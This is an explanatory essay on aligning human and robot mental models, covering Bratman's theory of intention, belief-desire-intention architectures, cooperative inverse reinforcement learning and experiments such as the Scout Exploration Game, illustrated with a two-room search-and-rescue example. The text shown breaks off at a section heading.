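# Aligning Human and Robot Mental Models: Beliefs, Desires and Intentions

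## What are beliefs, desires and intentions, and what does it mean to align them?

Human-robot teaming is the branch of robotics that deals with people and robots working on a shared task, such as searching a building after an accident. Each team member acts on an internal picture of the task, the surroundings and its teammates, which psychologists and roboticists call a mental model.

Research on aligning robots with people has mostly concerned values. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) describes value alignment as the problem of ensuring that the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their human users. But an agent's actions also depend on what it takes to be true (its beliefs) and what it has decided to do (its intentions), and teammates can differ on either.

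Suppose a person and a robot are searching a damaged building for one casualty, who is in either room A or room B. They can talk by radio, but neither sees everything the other sees. The search has two competing goals, reaching the casualty quickly and keeping the searchers out of danger. The person may think the casualty is in room A while the robot's sensor data point to room B. They may weigh speed against danger differently. Or they may agree on both points and still both head for room A, because neither knew which room the other had chosen.

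### Mental models and theory of mind

A mental model is usually defined as a long-term knowledge structure that a person uses to describe, explain and predict the world. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thinking as working with small-scale models of reality, and to Philip Johnson-Laird, who developed it into a theory in the early 1980s. Mental models simplify, and people can manage with quite inaccurate ones. For example, some people press the clear key on a calculator far more often than they need to, which always works but reflects a poor understanding of the machine. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, define a robot's mental model as the formal model of the world and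 task that its programmers give it so that it can make decisions.

Andrews and colleagues use "mental model" for lasting knowledge and "situation awareness" for knowledge of the present moment. By their definitions, the person's understanding of how ceilings collapse is part of her mental model, while her knowledge that a voice just came from room A is situation awareness. Roboticists mostly ignore this distinction. According to *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024), they have built mental models mainly around the three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The looser usage suits teams better because predicting the person's next move requires accounting for both kinds of knowledge.

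A shared mental model consists of the parts of teammates' mental models that agree well enough for each to anticipate the other. Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers proposed the idea in 1993 as a way to study team training. They suggested that each team member holds up to four models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates, and how the team divides roles and communicates. Later researchers often reduce these to a task model and a team model. Teammates can share a model without knowing all the same things. For example, the person does not need to know how the robot's laser scanner works, as long as she knows that it fails in smoke.

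A team model requires theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. This ability produces second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another agent believes, wants or intends. For example, the robot can correctly believe that the person thinks the casualty is in room A, even if the casualty is somewhere else.

### Why Bratman treats intention as a separate state

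An influential view in the philosophy of action reduces intentions to beliefs and desires. On this view, when someone raises her arm to hail a cab, her intention is just her desire for a cab together with her belief that raising her arm will get her one. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, thinks this leaves out planning. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even if she knows she cannot do both. But Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that it would be irrational to intend both, because her intentions have to fit into a single plan that she could carry out if her beliefs were true. He calls this requirement strong consistency, and it does not apply to ordinary desires.

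Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons to form intentions ahead of time instead of deciding on the spot. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce at the moment of action, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. He uses the example of a flight home on Sunday to show that intentions both raise questions and rule out some answers. Because he intends to fly, he has to decide how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he already plans to meet a friend then, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a taxi and a bus.

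An intention can do this job only if it resists reconsideration, which Bratman counts among its defining features. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might well choose a concert instead if she reconsidered, but that would take time and effort, and other plans may already depend on the first one. Bratman holds that it can be reasonable for her to go in even if reconsidering would have changed her mind. But if she discovers that she *cannot* do what she planned, she has to reconsider. Similarly, a searcher who has decided to search room A does not reconsider whenever she hears a creak from room B, but she does if she finds the door to A jammed.

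Bratman also notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options that seem equally attractive given their beliefs and desires. This may be the most useful point in the theory for a teammate. If rooms A and B look equally promising, a robot that knows all of a person's beliefs and desires still can't predict which room she will enter unless it also knows her intention.

An observer also cannot read intentions directly from behaviour. Bratman imagines a player with one hand on each of two video games, aiming at a target in each. She knows that the machines are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but she tries for both because this improves her chance of hitting one. Suppose she hits the first target. She seems to have hit it intentionally. But if that means she *intended* to hit it, then by symmetry she also intended to hit the other, and her intentions are inconsistent with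 her knowledge that she cannot hit both. Bratman concludes that she intended to try for each target, and that she can hit one intentionally without having intended to hit it.

Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records Hugh McCann's complaint that Bratman has too many intention-like states, and it names philosophers who still reduce intention to desire and belief. It also sets out a dilemma about why anyone should stick to a plan. If making a plan gives a reason to follow it, a foolish decision can justify itself. If it gives no reason, Bratman seems to be recommending a habit that sometimes produces irrational acts. He has since revised his answer, but the dispute continues.

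For robots, it matters little whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that even if they do, intentions plausibly play a different role from mere desires in an agent's reasoning, and that this is enough reason for a designer to represent them separately. The argument also applies to human-robot teams, because a robot that assumes its partner is about to do everything she wants to do will predict her badly.

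### From the theory to software

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the account into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. IRMA is a belief-desire-intention architecture, a kind of software that represents the three states separately. It has separate stores for beliefs, desires, and intentions organised into plans, and a library of recipes for action.

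In the search, it would work roughly as follows. The robot has adopted a plan to search room B but has not yet chosen a route. A means-end reasoner proposes routes, while an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings, such as a noise from room A. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with plans the robot has already adopted, such as a detour to room A. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options and adds new intentions to the plan. An override runs alongside the filter and sets conditions under which the robot considers a conflicting option after all. A cry for help from room A might be one. The robot deliberates constantly if the override is too sensitive, so its plans save it no work, and it drives past the casualty if the override is not sensitive enough.

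The 1988 paper did not specify what the override should contain. Cariani finds that the detailed proposals made since then either are too tied to particular tasks or require too much computation. He suggests that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting prospect is valuable enough along some dimension that the agent can check with almost no effort. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) addressed the problem with a formal theory that specifies when an agent may drop its goals. *Planning Agents* identifies Georgeff and Lansky's PRS, from 1987, as the first implemented belief-desire-intention architecture.

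### The robot's counterparts

Robots built in other ways usually have something that plays each role, with varying degrees of fit.

A robot's belief can be a stored fact. The system that Moorman and colleagues propose keeps a set of such facts and passes what follows from them to a planning program. Or the belief can be a probability distribution $b$, which gives each possible state $s$ of the world a probability $b(s)$. When an observation $o$ arrives, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

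$$b'(s) \propto P(o \mid s)\, b(s)$$

The robot updates a distribution by multiplying the old probability of each state by how likely the observation would be in that state, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. A list of facts is easier to put into words for a teammate, but it can't express being half convinced that the casualty is in room B, as a distribution can. Distributions can also cover what a person wants. The robot in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) keeps one over its partner's possible preferences and updates it after each action she selects, which amounts to a second-order belief in numerical form.

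The counterpart of desire is a goal or a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. When several goals compete, the score needs weights. In the simplest case the value of an outcome $x$ is

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(x)$$

where $g_i(x)$ measures how well $x$ serves goal $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that goal matters. In work on value alignment, the value function is this set of weights. (Reinforcement learning uses the same name for something else, the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards.)

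Of the three concepts, intention fits robots least well. Its counterpart is the robot's current plan or its policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. But a robot that recomputes its plan after every camera frame isn't committed to any plan, so it arguably has no intentions in Bratman's sense. Cariani grants that an agent doesn't need a separate filter on its deliberation when computation is effectively unlimited for the task. This removes only one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions. The other is coordination, which agents need however much computing power they have. A robot that changes course every few seconds is a poor partner for someone who has to choose a door based on where the robot seems to be going.

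A value function such as $V$ ranks outcomes, and most particular desires follow from that ranking together with beliefs. The person wants room A searched first because she cares about speed and thinks the casualty is there. A robot that shares her weights and learns of her belief can infer this desire. Extending alignment beyond values therefore mainly adds beliefs and intentions. It can also add some desires, since the robot's list of goals may be incomplete. For example, she may care about leaving evidence of the accident undisturbed, and the robot's function may have no weight for that.

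### In what sense a robot believes anything

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can reason from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from what he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act on them. For Dennett, whether to take the stance depends on how well it predicts. It adds nothing to knowing a thermostat's design, but for a robot that maps rooms, chooses routes and responds to calls, it is much quicker than tracing the code. Critics object that a machine could be predictable in this way and have no inner life. That may be a serious problem for a theory of minds, but a searcher doesn't need to resolve it to predict which room a robot will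 enter.

A more practical difficulty is that a person taking the stance attributes to the robot the beliefs it *ought* to have, which may not be the ones it has. The person watches it cross room B and concludes that it now knows whether anyone is in there, but its camera may have been pointing at the floor.

An engineer can check such a conclusion in a robot built like IRMA, because the robot stores the belief as an entry in memory. A robot run by a single neural network, trained to turn camera images into motor commands, may store no separate belief, desire or plan. An observer can still ascribe all three to it if that helps predict what it will do, but can check them only by watching how the robot behaves or by testing the network indirectly.

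### What "aligned" can mean

Two-way alignment requires the robot and the person to model each other correctly and adjust to each other. Each models the other's beliefs, desires and intentions, which makes six models. In the search, these models might contain the following.

| Component | The robot's model of the person | The person's model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | She thinks the casualty is in room A, because she heard a voice there. | It rates room B as more likely, because of a heat reading. |
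| Desire | She puts speed first and accepts some danger to herself. | It gives speed a high weight and damage to itself a low one. |
| Intention | She has settled on room A and will turn back only if she finds the way blocked. | It has adopted a plan to scan room B and will finish before answering new requests. |

Value alignment deals with desires, the middle row. Much earlier work on reconciling mental models was also one-way. Moorman and colleagues observe that it assumed either the human or the robot was an expert from whom the other learned, whereas in practice neither is likely to start with a complete model.

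Filling in the table does not yet settle what it takes for the two agents to be aligned. It can mean that their mental models match, so that both hold the same beliefs, weights and plans. It can mean that each predicts the other correctly. Moorman and colleagues put this condition into symbols. Let $\pi^H$ and $\pi^R$ be the policies that the human and the robot actually follow, $\pi^{H(R)}$ the policy the human expects of the robot, and $\pi^{R(H)}$ the policy the robot expects of the human. Reconciliation is complete when

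$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H) < \epsilon$$

for some measure of distance $d$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Or it can mean that both models are true, which the same framework treats as a further question, to be answered by comparison with the facts of the task.

Some of these conditions can easily hold while others fail. If both searchers think the casualty is in room A, and each knows the other thinks so, their beliefs match and each can predict the other, but the casualty may still be in room B. If the person favours A and the robot favours B, and each knows where the other is heading, their beliefs conflict but each can still predict the other. This may well be the better search, since it covers both rooms. If both correctly believe that the casualty is in A, but each expects the other to wait outside, their beliefs about the building are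 true and match, but they collide in the doorway because each predicted the other wrongly.

The person can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. She may expect the robot to enter room B because she thinks it has detected someone there, when it is only going through the rooms in a fixed order. She will then misjudge what it does next.

The three conditions also suit some components better than others. Only beliefs can be true or false, although an intention can be impossible to carry out, and a belief about someone's desire or intention can be false. For intentions, even matching is often the wrong goal. Two searchers who both intend to take room A have matching intentions, but they will do worse than two who split the rooms between them. Their intentions need to fit together into one plan that the pair could carry out, which in effect extends Bratman's consistency demand from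 one agent to two, and each searcher needs to know the other's part in the plan.

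## What has two-way alignment of values achieved?

A robot has to learn a person's values before it can share them, but people find it hard to state exactly how much each goal matters to them. Roboticists therefore often have the robot infer values from behaviour. In the most common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches while a person acts as if she were alone. It assumes that her actions are roughly optimal and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

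*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in this approach. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. This is easy to fix. The second, harder problem is that an efficient demonstration often teaches poorly. Someone making coffee as quickly as possible doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

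### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, such as a set of weights on goals. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning $\theta$ and the person benefits from teaching the robot, although nobody has programmed these behaviors into the game.

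In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, staples are worth slightly more, so an expert working alone would make two staples. If she does the same, a robot that assumes she is acting as that expert would concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, for a total value of $92(1-\theta) = 46.92$. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Making one of each is better for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

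A person can have good reason to violate the robot's assumption that she is an expert acting for herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations in simulation, on a grid with several areas of high reward. The expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive one also visited other good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstration.

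Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to account for what the person would do under every possible $\theta$. With five actions and eight possible reward functions, there are $5^8$, or 390,625, ways to assign an action to each reward function at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through them in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person knows everything relevant in the game, so once the planner fixes a plan for the robot, it can calculate her best reply for each $\theta$ directly. This also let them drop the assumption that she always picks the best action. They needed only a rule linking how good an action is to how likely she is to choose it.

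Another difficulty is that the strategies are optimal only if both players can agree on them beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such agreement is infeasible with real people and leave the problem to future work.

### A person who teaches and a robot that expects it

Fisac and colleagues tried to replace prior agreement with something people already do. Psychological studies of teaching suggest that teachers choose examples with the learner's current beliefs in mind, and that learners interpret the examples accordingly. In their version of the game, the person chooses action $a_H$ with probability

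$$P(a_H) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a_R$ the robot's action, and $b_R$ the robot's current belief about $\theta$. $Q$ is the best result the team can expect if she does $a_H$ now, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks good actions. Since $Q$ depends on $b_R$, an action that corrects the robot's mistake scores well even if it contributes nothing else. The robot expects her to choose this way and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

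One test of this used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. In one example, the person wants soup, which needs no spinach, but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that reads her actions literally fails to work out what she wants. A robot that expects her to teach it reasons that she would have added the spinach by now if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. With four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person ($\beta = 5$), the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the robot expected teaching, against 46% with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic person ($\beta = 1$), the figures were 29% and 24%, because her actions carried little information under either interpretation.

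The method still has a coordination problem. Suppose the person can press a blue button or a red one to request a blue or a red object. Matching the button to the object's color seems natural, but the opposite convention works just as well if both players expect it, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The person's choices also depend on $b_R$, which she can't see. Fisac and colleagues assume she can calculate it or infer it from the robot's actions, and they treat her errors as random noise in her choices.

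### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test with real people in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*. They built a browser game in which one participant commands three robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile map, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite one. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close. On the way, the team can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources.

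The value function in this game gives each of the four goals a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. The researchers gave each participant one of seven such functions, and the scouts did not know which. Four of the seven had a single dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources. The scouts began by weighting all four goals equally.

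In each round, every scout proposes a route and the participant accepts or rejects each one, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. If she accepts a scout's route, the scout follows it as far as the terrain allows. The other scouts make new plans with the updated weights and carry them out without asking again, because if they could keep proposing routes until she agreed, she would in effect be controlling them remotely.

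The scouts always propose what they currently think is best, even when they could learn more about the participant's values from a different proposal. The most informative proposal is usually the one they are least sure about, and Yuan and colleagues thought that a string of such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing what they think is best also gives the participant a clue to their current estimate of her values. If she cares about suspicious devices and all three scouts drive past them, she knows what to correct.

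### How the scouts update their estimate

The update starts from the likelihood of her answers under a given set of weights. Let $w$ be the scouts' current estimate of the four weights. Let $f_i$ be the forecast result on each goal if the team's plan includes scout $i$'s proposal, and $f_{\neg i}$ the forecast if it doesn't. The scouts assume that she judges each proposal separately and accepts it with probability

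$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta_1\, w \cdot f_i)}{\exp(\beta_1\, w \cdot f_i) + \exp(\beta_1\, w \cdot f_{\neg i})}$$

where $\beta_1$ measures how closely her answers track the value of the proposals. The likelihood of a complete answer is the product of these probabilities, using $1 - p_i$ for each rejection. The scouts then shift the weights in the direction that makes her actual answer $m$ more likely. That direction works out as

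$$g(m) = \beta_1 \sum_i (m_i - p_i)(f_i - f_{\neg i})$$

with $m_i = 1$ for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.

Suppose one scout proposes a detour that would gain 4 points on devices and lose 2 on time. With equal weights of 0.25 the net gain is 0.5, so with $\beta_1 = 1$ the scouts expect her to accept with probability 0.62. If she refuses, they move the weights a small step in the direction of $-0.62$ times $(4, -2)$, which lowers the weight on devices and raises the weight on time. They then adjust the weights so that they stay positive and sum to 1. The estimate hardly changes when she gives an answer they already expected.

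So far the scouts treat her as someone who simply judges proposals. The second part of the model treats her as a teacher who looks at all eight possible answers and favours those that will bring the scouts' estimate closest to her true weights $w^*$:

$$q(m \mid w, w^*) \propto \exp\big(-\beta_2\, \lVert w + \eta\, g(m) - w^* \rVert^2\big)$$

$\eta$ is the size of the learning step, so $w + \eta\, g(m)$ is the estimate the scouts would reach if they took answer $m$ at face value. The larger $\beta_2$ is, the more consistently she picks the most helpful answer.

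The combined update uses both parts:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_{m' \sim q}[g(m')]\big)$$

The term $\eta\, g(m)$ moves the weights according to the literal meaning of her answer. The last term moves them further in the direction that distinguishes her answer from the others she could have given. Similarly, if someone says she likes warm coffee, listeners infer that she doesn't like it hot, because otherwise she would have said so. If $\beta_2$ is zero, she is not teaching, and the last term vanishes.

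The scouts can't compute $q$ directly because it depends on $w^*$, which they are trying to learn. In place of $w^*$, they use $w + \eta\, g(m)$, the result of the literal update. The teaching term therefore builds on the scouts' first interpretation of her answer and can amplify any error in it. The model also assumes, as Fisac and colleagues did, that she knows the scouts' current weights. Here, the researchers could help meet this assumption by having the scouts explain themselves.

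### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a sentence on each route's benefits, such as ranking in the top 1% for saving time. The third saw that sentence plus a fuller account of what each route would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights were changing. The scouts used the same learning algorithm in all three groups.

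The researchers scored agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and ignores how far apart the weights are. If the true order of the four goals is time, devices, exploration, resources, and the scouts' ranking reverses the top two, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

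| Group | Scouts' estimate of her values (τ) | Her estimate of the scouts' values | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | about 0.2 | no improvement during the game | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | about 0.4 | improved, settling at about 75% of the game | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | about 0.5 | improved most, settling at about 50% of the game | 32.3 minutes |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.2 means the scouts ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.5 means about 75%. Guessing would give 50%. This is real progress from about 16 rounds of yes-or-no answers, but the scouts were still often wrong about which of two goals mattered more to the person they were working for.

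The final figures cover 135 students, 45 in each group. The researchers had removed 19 people who failed attention checks and another 13 whose alignment scores were outliers. Removing people based on the outcome tends to make differences between groups look more reliable than they are. But the differences in the scouts' estimates were significant at every quarter of the game (p < 0.001), so removing the outliers probably doesn't account for them.

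The researchers also measured how well participants understood the scouts' values. Every second round, participants set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end than at the start, even though the scouts always proposed the routes they rated best. Participants with full explanations were more accurate than both other groups throughout the second half. Those with brief explanations did not overtake the proposal-only group until the very end.

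Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a loop in which explanations help participants understand the scouts' current estimate of their values, so that they give better feedback, from which the scouts learn more. The timing does not fit this well. A quarter of the way through, the scouts in the brief-explanation group were already ahead of those in the proposal-only group, long before the participants had a better understanding of the scouts' values. Participants given full explanations understood the scouts clearly better, yet the scouts did not learn significantly more from them than from participants given brief ones. A simpler account is that participants learn from a brief explanation what a route is for. Someone instructed to put time first can then accept the time-saving routes without knowing the scouts' estimate of her values.

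In this game, about ten extra minutes of play left participants better informed, but the robot was not detectably better informed. The researchers give two possible reasons why the participants' extra understanding didn't help. Participants may have had no attention to spare for the longer explanations, or eight possible answers may be too few for a better-informed person to say anything more useful. If the second reason is right, a richer way of answering might let the person's understanding improve the robot's.

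Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game was too safe, since the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake on the way.

### Do people teach as the model expects?

Every group played with the same scouts, so the experiment compares explanations but doesn't show whether the teaching term in the update helps. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), tested that idea more directly by asking people to teach a simulated learner which tiles on a five-by-five map were good or bad. At each step, the participant saw ten arrows, each suggesting a move from one tile, and picked the most helpful. Each participant taught one learner that took the arrows literally and one that also considered the arrows the participant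 hadn't chosen. The second learner came significantly closer to the true rewards on all the maps. But when a computer picked the arrows at random, considering the unchosen ones didn't help, because the learner treated random choices as deliberate.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, are more sceptical. They ask which mistake is worse, reading a teacher literally or reading a non-teacher as a teacher, and they prove that the second can never turn out better than the first. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff to a person of type $H$ working with a robot of type $R$. Then

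$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher}, \text{teaching-aware})$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as someone who isn't teaching. The right-hand one holds because a literal robot is the best possible match for someone who isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people had walked across a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that a learner would study their route. Even for them, the robot that expected teaching identified the dangerous tiles no more accurately than the literal one, and slightly less accurately on average. The teaching model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. This explains part of the robot's poor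 performance, but it still did better than the literal robot in simulations with such a mixture of people, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways.

The two studies may conflict less than it seems. Choosing one arrow from ten is a much narrower task than walking a route, and a learner can easily work out which arrows the person passed over. The scouts' commander has only eight possible answers, so her task is closer to choosing an arrow. But she can only teach the scouts effectively if she knows roughly what they currently believe, and participants who saw only the scouts' proposals didn't know this. Some of their scouts may have done badly because they mistook ordinary judgements for attempts to teach them.

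### What the game leaves out

In the Scout game, the participant and the scouts can disagree about almost nothing except values. She learns about the map only from the scouts, through an interface that shows where they are and what they have found. If a scout mistook a harmless circuit for a bomb, she would have no other information to contradict it. She can also see most of the scouts' plans, because the interface shows each proposed route before a scout takes it, but it doesn't show the route that replaces one she has rejected.

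Yuan and colleagues model the scouts' mental state as beliefs about the map, the user's values and which explanations she finds useful, but their experiment measured agreement only on values. The researchers assigned her those values instead of using her own, displayed them on her screen as exact percentages and kept them fixed. In this form of two-way alignment, the scouts change what they pursue as they learn about the user, while she learns about them but never has reason to change her goals.

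The researchers also left the effect of alignment on task performance to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team with a tau of 0.5 explores the map better than one with a tau of 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues call their mental models primitive compared with those people form of one another. In more complicated settings, they write, alignment could also cover each team member's abilities, duties and roles, as well as what actions require and lead to. Unlike the weights for a single mission, this knowledge carries over between tasks. They suggest that a person and a robot could build it up by playing several games together, with the robot gradually replacing its general model of people with one fitted to its partner.

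### When the person has to guess the robot's belief

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person knows what the robot believes about her values. In its version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, she has only an estimate of that belief, written $b_H(b_R)$. This estimate is a second-order belief, and it can be wrong. She chooses her actions with the same formula as in the work of Fisac and colleagues, but with her estimate in place of the robot's actual belief.

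She forms the estimate with a particle filter, a method of tracking something hidden by means of many competing guesses. In the ChefWorld kitchen, each guess is a complete set of probabilities that the robot might be assigning to the recipes, and she starts with 100 of them. After each round she updates every guess with the robot's own learning rule, working out what a robot with that belief would now think. Then she watches what the robot does and reweights each guess $b_i$ by how well it predicted the action:

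$$\omega_i \leftarrow \pi_R(a_R \mid s, b_i)\,\omega_i$$

If the robot reaches for the spinach, the human gives more weight to guesses in which it expects salad and less to those in which it expects soup. She then draws a new set of 100 by copying the old guesses in proportion to their weights, so that implausible ones disappear. She uses the remaining guesses to predict what the robot is likely to do next, and updates $b_H(b_R)$ accordingly.

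Li and colleagues, however, drop the assumption only for the person. The robot still acts as if she knew what it believes. When it chooses an action or interprets hers, it uses its own belief in place of her estimate of that belief, because the two should eventually converge. Early in a task, when her estimate is likely to be furthest off, the robot may misinterpret an action meant to correct a belief it doesn't hold.

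Their experiments used only simulated people and compared the method with three others, including two versions of the algorithm by Malik and colleagues, in ChefWorld and in a grid where the players collect rewards. Over ten runs per experiment, the robot using the new method became the most confident of the person's true preference in ChefWorld, and in the grid its estimates ended up closest to the truth. It also earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens, with eight or ten recipes. The conditions favoured the method, because the simulated person chose her actions by the rule it assumes. She also took the robot's actions into account only with the methods that score the two players' actions jointly, so part of the advantage may come from a more cooperative partner.

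A further experiment varied $\beta$, which controls how reliably she picks good actions. At $\beta = 0.5$ she acted almost at random, and neither her estimate of the robot's belief nor the robot's estimate of her preference settled. At $\beta$ values of 1, 5 and 10, her estimate came to match the robot's belief after about 260, 140 and 80 steps respectively. But the robot was less confident of her true preference at $\beta = 10$ than at $\beta = 5$. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational person is less inclined to take slightly inferior actions that teach the robot well. They conclude that agreement about the robot's belief is necessary for value alignment but not sufficient.

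Their results support well the claim that knowing the robot's beliefs is not sufficient for teaching it a preference. A person can know exactly what the robot thinks she wants and still do nothing that would distinguish her real preference from the alternatives. The evidence that this knowledge is necessary is weaker, because near-random actions would stop the robot learning her preference whatever she knew about its beliefs. In the Scout game, the scouts in the proposal-only group learned something about their commanders' values even though the commanders learned nothing measurable about the scouts' values. Knowing more about the robot's beliefs may well speed up teaching, but some teaching evidently works without it.

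Li and colleagues call their goal "belief alignment", but the beliefs are all about the person's preferences. Both players see the whole kitchen, so neither can be wrong about whether someone has already chopped the tomatoes.

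## Why might shared values not be enough?

Suppose the person and the robot searching the damaged building want exactly the same thing, which is far more value alignment than the scouts of Yuan and colleagues achieved. Finding the casualty in the first room searched is worth 10 to both, and finding it in the second is worth only 4 because that takes longer. They can still do badly if their beliefs differ or their plans clash.

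### Same values, different beliefs

The person and the robot both start with even odds that the casualty is in room A or room B. The person then hears a report that is twice as likely if the casualty is in A as if the casualty is in B. The robot gets a sensor reading that is eight times as likely if the casualty is in B. Neither knows about the other's evidence, so the person puts the probability of B at 1/3 and the robot puts it at 8/9.

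If the report and the reading are independent, we can combine them with Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds. Odds of eight to one for B and two to one for A give four to one for B, a probability of 0.8.

Now suppose they have to move together, perhaps because the robot lifts debris and she opens doors. If $p$ is the probability that the casualty is in B, starting with B is worth $10p + 4(1-p)$ and starting with A is worth $4p + 10(1-p)$.

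| Whose belief | Probability of B | Value of starting with A | Value of starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's | 1/3 | 8 | 6 |
| The robot's | 8/9 | 4.67 | 9.33 |
| Both sets of evidence pooled | 0.8 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

The person and the robot apply the same values but reach opposite answers. If the person leads, they start with A. Given their combined knowledge, A is worth 5.2, but they could have had 8.8. Further work on values can't recover the difference of 3.6, because their values already match.

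A robot that was less sure of her values might even learn the wrong ones from her choice to start with A. If it assumes that she shares its beliefs and chooses well, starting with A looks like a mistake that loses about 4.7 points. It can explain her choice only by supposing that entering B first carries a penalty for her of at least that size. It might conclude that she is afraid of the ceiling in there, when she has just heard different news.

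A difference in belief does harm only when it changes what the team does. If her report had favoured B by two to one, she would still be much less confident than the robot, but both would start with B. If they could search separately, they could take one room each.

### Same values and beliefs, clashing plans

Suppose instead that they can split up and that neither has any evidence, so their beliefs match as well as their values. If they take one room each, the result is worth 10. If they both take the same room, they have an even chance of finding the casualty there and otherwise have to move on to the other, so the result is worth 7 on average. The two ways to split the rooms are equally good, so their shared values and beliefs don't favour either. If each flips a coin, they end up in different rooms half the time, for an average of 8.5. Agreeing on a split beforehand would raise that average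 by 1.5.

Agreeing about the building can make the human and the robot more likely to collide. Say they have pooled their evidence and both put the probability of B at 0.8. Neither has any idea what the other will do, so each sensibly heads for the likelier room. Because they reason in the same way from the same beliefs, they both search B first, which is worth 8.8 rather than the 10 they would get by splitting up.

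An arbitrary rule, such as the robot always taking the room on the left, would solve this. It would also help if the robot could see in time which door she was heading for. Bratman gave intentions this coordinating role.

The sizes of these losses depend on the numbers. There would be no loss if there were only one plausible place to look and no benefit from splitting up.

### A goal based on a mistaken picture of the robot

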